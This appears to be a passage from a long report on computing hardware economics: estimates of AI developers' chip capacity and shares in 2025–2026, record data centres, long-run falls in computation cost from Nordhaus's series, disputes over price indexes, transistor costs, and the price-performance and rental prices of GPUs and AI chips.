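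OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives an average of about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power capacity.

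Anthropic had not published its power capacity, so Epoch AI used a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. A rival's estimate is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Epoch AI knows about Anthropic's data centres. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

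Google DeepMind's computing power can be estimated from Google's total. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. That gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100-equivalents (5 million × 0.69 × 0.46). The two guesses could easily be wrong by enough to put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI.

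It is also debatable whether OpenAI's total should include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI excludes them because OpenAI neither pays for them nor controls them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them.

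### Under half of the world total

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together used less than half. OpenAI's share depends on how long chips take to install. Its 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 11% of the 16 million running if installation takes three months, or 14% to 15% of the 12 million running if it takes six.

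The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. A longer delay lowers the total to 12 million and also reduces the number of chips that Google and Meta had running, so the five would have used about 5.7 million, or 47%.

Much of the remaining capacity runs recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Recommendation systems are now large neural networks of the same general type as language models, and Meta credits them with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching video on Instagram. Google runs similar systems for advertising. It also uses AI chips for search, translation and self-driving cars, and rents chips to outside customers.

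Other companies train smaller language models or run free ones that anyone can download. Developers also use AI chips to generate images and video, control robots and study biology. Nobody has published a full breakdown, so it is unclear how more than five million H100-equivalents are used. That is what remains of the 16 million after subtracting the five developers' 6.1 million, the 2.7 million that Google and Meta used for other purposes and the 1.9 million in China.

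AI developers divide their computing capacity between research and serving customers. OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. A developer with many customers can therefore still have most of its chips available for research and training.

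### How the shares changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the rest of the world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. Anthropic's cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, and its spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 80% of OpenAI's average planned quarterly spending for that year.

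There is no full count of use for late 2026, but a rough extrapolation is possible. If about 40 million H100-equivalents were sold by the end of September and take three months to install, about 40 million will be running at the end of December:

- OpenAI would have 5.2 million if its capacity tripled during the year and 7 million if it quadrupled, or 13% to 17% of the total.
- Anthropic would have 4.8 million, or 12%, if its capacity grew fourfold, in line with its spending.
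- The two together would have 25% to 30%, compared with about 18% a year earlier.

If Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory only kept pace with the world total, and SpaceXAI had about 0.8 million left after renting chips to others, the five would use 43% to 48%. They may therefore still use less than half, but the likely error is larger than the gap between this estimate and 50%.

SpaceX now rents out AI chips as well as using them to develop its own AI. Its two Colossus data centres had around 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 of them, and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent a similar amount from October, even though it owns more AI chips than any other company.

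Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Epoch AI had expected it to receive and own about 600,000 TPUs in 2026. But *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, which would buy at most 40,000 TPUs at $12,000 each. Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, so it will probably keep depending on other companies' property for years.

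### The largest single data centre

The record for the most computing capacity at one site has passed between several companies since August 2024. Epoch AI lists these holders:

| Date | Data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
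| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 (projected) | New Carlisle | Amazon | 820,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |

A line fitted to the observed records rises 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. There are few data points, and each could be off by 30% or by several months. When Epoch AI varied the data within such errors, most fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the same rate for quarterly sales of AI computing capacity since 2022.

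Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion data centre could reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The fitted trend predicts about 5.3 million for that date, so even Hyperion would be below the trend, though within its margin of error.

The record for the largest single site is a poor guide to which company has the most computing capacity. Google has not held it since 2024 because it spreads its chips over many campuses, the largest of which had about 310,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. xAI held the record with Colossus 1 while owning far fewer chips than any of the four largest hyperscalers. A site's owner may also differ from its user. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana serves Anthropic, and supplied about 40% of the capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

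Capacity at one site matters most for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and long distances make that harder. A company's total capacity determines how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve at once, and the chips for this work can be almost anywhere. The owner of even the largest site may divide it among several projects or tenants instead of using it as one training cluster. Developers can also link campuses for a single training run, but so far only on a smaller scale.

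## How fast have processors become cheaper since the first computers?

The amount of computation a dollar buys hardly changed in the century before the first electronic computers, then doubled about every 18 months from the mid-1940s to 2006. Ordinary processors have improved more slowly since then, although economists disagree about the size of the slowdown. No single test covers the whole period, because most of the early machines could do little except add.

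### From clerks to microprocessors

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the most careful long series. It collects prices and speeds for 253 devices and compares each with a clerk using pencil and paper. One unit of computer power is that of a clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

To get from the clerk to a microprocessor, Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. For machines built before about 1944 he relied on addition time. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, for example, a clerk needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which made the machine six times as fast. If a machine could not multiply, Nordhaus assumed that its operator added repeatedly. He linked these early devices to later ones with a formula from the roboticist Hans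 Moravec:

power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The first bracket is a rough measure of how much information each operation handles, so a machine that works with longer numbers scores higher. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven in eight operations are additions. For computers from the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s, Nordhaus mostly used a more detailed formula, which its inventor had calibrated against real workloads. For later computers, he used benchmark programs that play chess, compile code or simulate the weather.

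Errors can build up in a chain like this because each link adds its own. Nordhaus checked the chain by having a colleague time an ordinary Dell PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC then came out as 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. The two figures agree well, but the check covers only arithmetic.

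The other half of the calculation is cost. Nordhaus spread each machine's purchase price over its working hours, added running costs, and converted everything to constant dollars. His regression gives these rates:

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Yearly gain in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 18 months |
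| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 14 months |

The logarithmic rate is ln(1 + *g*), the divisor in the doubling-time formula. It is close to the ordinary growth rate *g* when growth is slow but well below it when growth is fast, which explains some of the conflicting percentages in this literature.

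The estimate for the years before 1945 is too imprecise to distinguish from no progress. Mechanical calculators were up to about ten times as fast as a clerk, but they were expensive and still needed an operator. A break in the trend at 1944 fits the data best, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. Nordhaus could not determine the cause or exact timing of the slowdown between the 1960s and the 1980s.

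A dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much computation in 2006 as in 1850. The paper's conclusion says 2 trillion, but over 156 years the difference changes the average growth rate by less than one percentage point. An hour's wages bought 73 trillion times as much as in 1850, because wages had also risen.

The early figures are rough, and some estimates of the same machine's speed differ by a factor of three. The later figures depend on the choice of benchmark. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose by 62% a year on Nordhaus's index but by 52% on WorldBench, a test built from ordinary office programs (both rates are logarithmic). Nordhaus argued that the whole series probably understates progress, since no amount of money could have bought a modern weather simulation in 1900.

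### A worked comparison

An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), lists each machine individually, including the original IBM PC of 1981 and the Dell Dimension 4300S of 2002. It measures computer power in a different unit from the 2007 version, but this does not affect ratios between machines.

1. The IBM PC has a speed of 0.2 million units per second and the Dell 2,760 million, so the Dell is 13,800 times as fast. Its clock ticks about 360 times as often, and it does nearly 40 times as much work per tick.
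2. The IBM PC cost $3,500 and the Dell $1,110. In 1996 dollars these prices are $5,610 and $998.
3. The listed costs imply a yearly capital charge of 20% of the price, spread over 2,000 hours of use. This comes to 56 cents an hour for the IBM PC and 10 cents for the Dell.
4. Running costs add about 15 cents an hour for the IBM PC and 17 cents for the Dell, for totals of 71 cents and 27 cents.
5. In an hour the IBM PC performs 720 million units of computation, so a dollar buys about 1.01 billion. The Dell performs 9.9 trillion, so a dollar buys about 36.8 trillion, or 36,400 times as much.
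6. The gap is 21 years. The logarithmic growth rate is ln(36,400) / 21 = 0.50 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.50, or just under 17 months.

If you count only the purchase price, the gain is about 78,000-fold and the doubling time falls to between 15 and 16 months. The two measures differ because running costs make up almost two-thirds of the Dell's hourly cost, so further cuts to its purchase price would do little to lower the total.

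Progress was slower in the preceding decades. By the same accounting, the cost of computation fell 66,000-fold in the 35 years between ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, and the IBM PC. This means computation per dollar doubled every 26 months on average.

### Other long series

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a comparable series in 2006. According to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), it measures processors in millions of instructions per second per 2004 dollar, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The series includes only machines that beat every earlier one. Gaps in the data are therefore less of a problem, because missing a mediocre machine changes nothing, but the series tracks the best value on the market rather than the typical value.

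Koh and Magee fitted a single constant growth rate to the whole period. Nagy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that doubling times had become shorter over the twentieth century, which is broadly what Nordhaus's table shows too. (A later section discusses whether any of these curves is truly exponential.)

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) extended Koh and Magee's series with figures from hardware review sites and found that instructions per second per inflation-adjusted dollar were still growing exponentially. Instructions per second can overstate the improvement in this period, however, because chips were gaining speed mainly by adding cores, which are separate processors on one piece of silicon, and a program benefits only if its work can be divided among them.

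The best-known chart is Ray Kurzweil's, which plots calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 onward. It counts a calculation on a tabulating machine as equivalent to one on a microprocessor. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

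Kurzweil's earliest rate is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's data. Doubling every three years for 40 years multiplies performance per dollar by about 10,000, while Nordhaus's regression implies a factor of about 12. Selecting only good machines closes part of the gap. For example, in the 2002 table, the cost of computation fell about 300-fold between a Burroughs adding machine of 1905 and EDSAC, a British computer of 1949. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation, so Nordhaus's series is the better guide to the early decades.

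The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 with one new point, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card. The card cost $270 and is rated at about 21.5 teraFLOP/s at 32-bit precision. The post concludes that performance per dollar was still accelerating and that the doubling time had fallen to about 11 months.

One data point cannot support that conclusion, and other data contradict it. A former chip designer replied that, on Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware, successive hundredfold gains had taken six, nine and then eleven years, which correspond to doubling times of 11, 16 and 20 months. The RX 7600 delivers 9.5 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the GTX 980, Nvidia's $549 gaming card of 2014, which suggests an even slower pace of one doubling every 32 months before adjusting for inflation. The true pace may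 be slower still, because the RX 7600 is a budget card, and budget cards usually offer more FLOP/s per dollar than expensive ones like the GTX 980.

### How economists adjust prices for quality

Government statisticians have a harder job than Nordhaus, because they need a price index for products that change every year. If the average processor still costs $300, as it did last year, but is now 20% faster, buyers get more for their money, and the index should fall.

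The traditional solution is the matched-model method, in which statisticians track the price of each product while it is on sale and average the changes. Postrel explains in *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* that a new product enters the index as a separate item. The method therefore captures an improvement only if sellers cut the price of the old model when the new one arrives.

The alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. A simple version for processors is:

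ln *p* = *a* + *d* × *D* + *b*₁ ln(speed) + *b*₂ ln(cores) + *b*₃ ln(memory on the chip) + error

*p* is the price of one chip. *D* is 0 if the price comes from the first year and 1 if it comes from the second. The *b* coefficients measure how much more buyers pay for a chip with more of each characteristic, and *d* is the change in price that those characteristics do not explain. If *d* is −0.30, a chip of unchanged quality costs 26% less in the second year (1 − *e*^−0.30). Repeating the regression for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplying the price ratios (*e*^*d*) gives an index.

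Estimates of the price decline depend heavily on the method and the product measured. From 1969 to 2004 the official American index for computers and peripherals fell by about 19% a year relative to general prices, while Nordhaus found that the cost of computation fell by 51% a year over almost the same period. He thought part of the gap arose because official statisticians priced components rather than performance. He also pointed out that computers had come to include much besides the processor. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 chip cost $218, while the Dell PC that contained it cost $809. But this second effect is small over decades. Excluding everything but the processor raises a 45% annual fall since 1965 only to about 48%.

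### Did microprocessor prices stop falling?

The dispute over the official index for microprocessors concerns a much more sudden change. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, gives these average rates for the index that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published:

| Period | Yearly fall in the official index |
|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | about 50% |
| 1999–2004 | about 49% |
| 2005–2007 | 38% |
| 2007–2011 | 11% |
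| 2011–early 2015 | 3% |

In the year to January 2015 the index fell by only about 1%. The bureau stopped publishing it that April, apparently to protect confidential data.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that the collapse was mostly a measurement error. Intel, which dominated the market, used to cut a chip's list price as it aged, but they found that these list prices became much stickier over the 2000s. If Intel sells a chip for $300, and a year later introduces one that is 40% faster at the same price without cutting the old chip's price, the matched-model index records no change, even though $300 now buys a chip that is 40% faster.

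Their preferred hedonic index follows the official one closely until 2004 and then falls faster. From 2008 to 2013 it fell by 43% a year, compared with 8% for the official index. At those rates, a dollar bought nearly 17 times as much processor quality in 2013 as in 2008 by their measure, but only 1.5 times as much by the official one.

Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, agrees that quality matters but thinks the slowdown was real. He compiled two decades of Intel's list prices, and both his matched-model and hedonic indexes for desktop chips show a marked slowdown. His matched-model index fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s and by less than 10% a year after 2009. Sticky list prices could have biased that index just as they biased the official one, so his data on performance are stronger evidence. They come from standard benchmarks that time a chip on a single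 task:

| Period | Yearly gain, integer programs | Yearly gain, floating-point programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% |
| 2000–2004 | 33–34% | 33–34% |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 25% |

If prices stay constant and performance rises by 17% to 25% a year, the price per unit of performance falls by 15% to 20% a year. For it to fall by 43% a year, performance per dollar must rise by 75% a year. The difference would have to come from lower prices, extra cores, or a regression that overvalues speed.

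Flamm favours the last explanation. He argues that Byrne and colleagues left out characteristics that affect what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay for it. An example with invented numbers shows how this could exaggerate the fall in prices. Suppose chips that are 10% faster than others on sale also have extra features worth another 10%, so they sell for about 20% more. A regression that includes speed but not the other features attributes the whole premium to speed. If every chip then becomes 20% faster at an unchanged price, with no new features, the regression counts this as a 44% gain in quality (1.2 × 1.2) and gives a 31% fall in quality-adjusted prices, when the correct figure is 17%.

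Byrne and colleagues saw another problem with their result. If processors were becoming cheaper so quickly, computers should have been too, yet the official price index for computing equipment was falling slowly by historical standards. They suspected that this index was also faulty, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope for better*.

The official figure of 3% is almost certainly too low, because chips at a given price kept improving much faster than that. Byrne and colleagues explain convincingly why the index failed, but their replacement figure of 43% is harder to accept for everyday work. It is more plausible for jobs that keep every core busy.

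### The cost of a transistor

Another way to look for a slowdown is to ask what transistors cost to make. Factories print chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and Flamm breaks the cost down like this:

cost per transistor = processing cost per mm² of silicon × mm² per transistor

For decades each new generation of manufacturing halved the area of a transistor. Processing wafers became more expensive, but the industry kept offsetting this by moving to larger ones. With the cost per square millimetre roughly constant, a new generation every three years reduces the cost of a transistor by 21% a year, and one every two years by 29%.

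Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers, 300 mm across, around 2002. They never adopted the next size, 450 mm, so processing costs per square millimetre kept rising. According to figures Intel showed its investors in 2015, these costs rose 2.5-fold between the 130-nanometre generation (2002) and the 14-nanometre generation (2014), but each transistor took up only about 4% as much silicon, so its cost fell by 89%. That is about 17% a year, which means the number of transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost doubled every 3.8 years. Flamm noticed that the area per transistor had shrunk by exactly the same percentage for five generations in a row, and suspected that Intel had drawn a trend line rather than reporting averages from its factories.

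By contrast, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay others to make them, complained from about 2012 that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Published charts showed the cost of a transistor reaching its minimum at 28 nanometres and then rising. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years. Samsung's head of foundry marketing said that transistors cost more at 14 nanometres than before.

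However, GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer, published a chart in 2015 that showed costs still falling. Flamm suggests that both kinds of chart can be right, because the manufacturer's figures cover only processing, while the customers' probably include the cost of designing a chip. One estimate puts the design cost of an advanced chip at under $30 million at 90 nanometres, $170 million at 28 to 32 nanometres and $270 million at 14 to 16. A design cost of $270 million adds $54 to each chip if it is spread over five million chips, but only $1.35 if it is spread over 200 million. Transistors may well have stopped getting cheaper at 28 nanometres for a company with modest sales, even though they kept getting cheaper for Apple.

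Later wafer prices allow a rough check of this. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) estimates what TSMC charged for a wafer of each generation in 2020. The table combines these estimates with the published sizes and transistor counts of Apple's phone processors. It ignores defective chips, wasted silicon at the wafer's edge and design costs.

| Generation | Example | Transistors per mm² | Wafer price, 2020 | Cost per billion transistors |
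|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | A7 (2013) | 10 million | $2,891 | $4.20 |
| 16 nm | A10 (2016) | 26 million | $3,984 | $2.10 |
| 7 nm | A12 (2018) | 83 million | $9,346 | $1.60 |
| 5 nm | A14 (2020) | 134 million | $16,988 | $1.80 |

On these figures, transistors in high-volume chips became more than 60% cheaper between the 28- and 7-nanometre generations, so the claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nanometres is wrong for such chips. Transistors became slightly more expensive at 5 nanometres, but that process was new in 2020, and manufacturers usually charge less as a process matures.

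More recent prices suggest that the old pattern has not returned. Press reports in 2025 put the price of a wafer of TSMC's 2-nanometre generation at about $30,000, almost 1.8 times the 2020 price for 5 nanometres. To keep the cost per transistor the same, transistor density would have to rise by the same factor. TSMC's figures for typical chips imply that density rose only about 1.5 times over those generations, which would make each transistor nearly 20% more expensive. This comparison does not adjust for inflation, and large customers probably pay less than the reported price.

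A processor can improve even when its transistors do not get cheaper, because designers can use them better and newer ones consume less power. But in the twentieth century, chips got faster and transistors got cheaper at the same time, which produced the very short doubling times in Nordhaus's table.

### Ordinary processors up to 2026

None of these series covers ordinary processors up to 2026. Nordhaus's data end in 2006, Muehlhauser and Rieber's around 2014, and Flamm's benchmark results in 2016. The single point for 2023 on Kurzweil's chart represents a graphics card. Any figure for the past decade is therefore partly an extrapolation.

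Benchmark results are probably the best basis for an estimate. If processor prices stay the same, gains of 17% to 25% a year mean that performance per dollar doubles every three to four and a half years. Performance has grown faster for software that can use many cores, and inflation makes the gain in constant dollars a little larger. A doubling every two to four years is a reasonable estimate for ordinary processors since the mid-2000s, compared with every 14 months in the decade before.

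At 17% to 25% growth a year, a dollar would buy 23 to 87 times as much single-task performance in 2026 as in 2006. Had the pace of 1995–2006 continued, it would buy about 190,000 times as much, and a $300 processor would match $57 million worth of the processors on sale in 2006. No ordinary processor comes close to that. Forecasts that apply Nordhaus's average growth rate to today's PCs are therefore far too optimistic, although gains have been faster for work that suits graphics processors and AI chips.

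## How fast is AI computing becoming cheaper?

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, enough to double performance per dollar every 1.7 years. That is faster than graphics processors improved over the previous 15 years, and probably faster than ordinary processors have improved since the mid-2000s. The rate depends on which chips analysts include and what they count as performance. The price of renting chips can still rise, as the hourly price of an H100 did in 2026.

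### Graphics processors from 2006 to 2021

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published a widely used estimate in 2022. They merged two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and fitted an exponential trend to 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. They left out cards from before 2006, most of which had no published FLOP/s figures and were hard to use for anything except graphics. The last column of the table extends each trend over 15 years.

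| Sample | GPUs | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, at 32 bits | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 68-fold |
| GPUs used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 150-fold |
| Best performance per dollar in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 34-fold |
| GPUs with a 16-bit rating, at 16 bits | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 92-fold |

The machine-learning GPUs improved fastest partly because researchers changed what they bought. Their older GPUs were middling value for their time, while their later ones were among the best available. For example, if the typical GPU's performance per dollar doubles while researchers switch from typical GPUs to ones that are 50% better value, they get three times the performance per dollar. The sample is also small, and the interval around its doubling time is wide enough to include the doubling times of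 all the other samples.

Over the 15 years, performance per dollar rose 68-fold for the typical GPU and 34-fold for the best GPUs, so the ratio of the best to the typical halved. Someone who always bought the best value saw less improvement because they started with a better card.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's preferred estimate was that GPU price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, and they thought a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. A 2019 AI Impacts study estimated 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a faster kind of 16-bit arithmetic, but the 1.8-year figure rested on only nine data points. "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs become 25 times better every five years, implies a doubling every 13 months and does not fit the data for this period.

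### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

A trend through a list of products gives an obscure card the same weight as a bestseller. For a study of AI chips in 2026, Epoch AI instead weighted 24 chips by how much customers spent on them in each quarter. The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The formula is:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

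Here unitsᵢ is the number of chips of model *i* sold in the quarter, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. TPP (total processing performance) is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at both 8-bit precision (1,979 teraFLOP/s × 8) and 16-bit precision (989 × 16). Doubling a chip's speed only by halving its precision therefore doesn't change its TPP.

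Epoch AI publishes the performance per dollar of each chip relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying these figures by spending gives the average for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending ($ billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
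| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Others | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

An H100 at $26,000 delivers 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. The average dollar bought 2.33 times as much (139.8 / 60.12), or about 1.4 × 10^12, which agrees with the published total.

The same calculation for other quarters shows when the improvement happened. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

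| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. By the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell chips already accounted for most of the spending, growth had nearly stopped.

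The 49% is the slope of a line fitted to all twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the adjustment for inflation, it would be 45%. The interval is probably too narrow as a guide to the long-run rate, because it comes from resampling the quarters, and most of their growth came from a single change of hardware generation. The next change could easily bring a larger or smaller jump.

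Export controls also lowered the average. The H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China, offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, the average for the second quarter of 2024 would have been 1.05 instead of 0.98, so H20 sales explain part of the flat period.

### From the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison avoids depending on one generation. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so Epoch AI calculates that it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, the annual rate is:

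37^(1/9) − 1 = 0.49, or 49% a year

This happens to equal the rate for 2023 to 2025, which makes it less likely that Blackwell gave an unusually flattering picture.

Lower precision explains part of the 200-fold gain, even though TPP corrects for the number of bits. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 teraFLOP/s for 4-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The P100 reaches about 19 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 300. Halving the number of bits would leave TPP unchanged if it doubled the speed, but the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so the correction removes only part of the benefit. The next table compares FLOP/s without this correction, with the P100 always at 16 bits.

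| GB300's precision | Speed (teraFLOP/s) | Multiple of the P100's speed | Gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 130 | 24-fold | 42% |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 260 | 48-fold | 54% |
| 4-bit | 15,000 | 790 | 144-fold | 74% |

The GB300 is six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. TPP divides by four to adjust for the shorter numbers, so lower precision still contributes a factor of 1.5 to the 200-fold increase. Without that factor, performance per dollar would have grown by about 42% a year instead of 49%.

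Much of the remaining gain came from circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic, which the P100 lacked. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit matrix arithmetic is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chips. For programs that cannot use matrix circuits, price-performance has improved very slowly. The GB300 is only about eight times as fast as the P100 at 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose circuits, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much of this computing as it did nine years earlier.

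Lower-precision numbers save money only if the model still works well with them and the chip can do arithmetic on them directly. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth* compares two 4-bit versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model on Nvidia's B200. One uses the chip's native 4-bit format. The other stores its numbers in 4 bits but generally has to convert them to a wider format before calculating, and it costs 2.45 to 2.74 times as much per million tokens.

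### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

By these figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 1.9 times as much. The prices are not comparable, however, because Epoch AI uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips but the procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's, which leaves out the profit they would add if they sold the chips. Better engineering may also explain some of the difference.

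If Google sold the v6e for 2.5 times what it pays, a gross margin of 60% (1 − 1/2.5), the chip would offer no more performance per dollar than a GB300. The equivalent margin for Trainium2 is 47%. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its 2025 fiscal year, so ordinary chip-industry profits could eliminate both chips' advantage for an outside buyer.

Google and Amazon do save money by designing their own chips, which gives them good reason to continue. Google and Broadcom recently started selling TPUs to outside customers. The data don't include those sales yet, but their prices should eventually allow a fairer comparison.

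### Purchase prices and rents

Many AI companies rent all their chips, so the price that matters to them is the hourly rent. The rent has to cover electricity and other running costs, plus the cost of the hardware spread over the hours it is rented. For example, an H100 might cost $26,000, plus $10,000 for its share of the server. If the owner spreads that cost over four years, or about 35,000 hours, and customers rent the chip for 80% of that time, the hardware costs the owner $1.28 per rented hour.

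The owner may charge much more or less than this. The purchase price is a sunk cost, so an owner with idle chips will accept almost any rent above the running costs. When customers are queuing, the owner can charge as much as they are willing to pay.

H100 rental prices have moved far more than purchase prices. Epoch AI's calculations use a purchase price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026.

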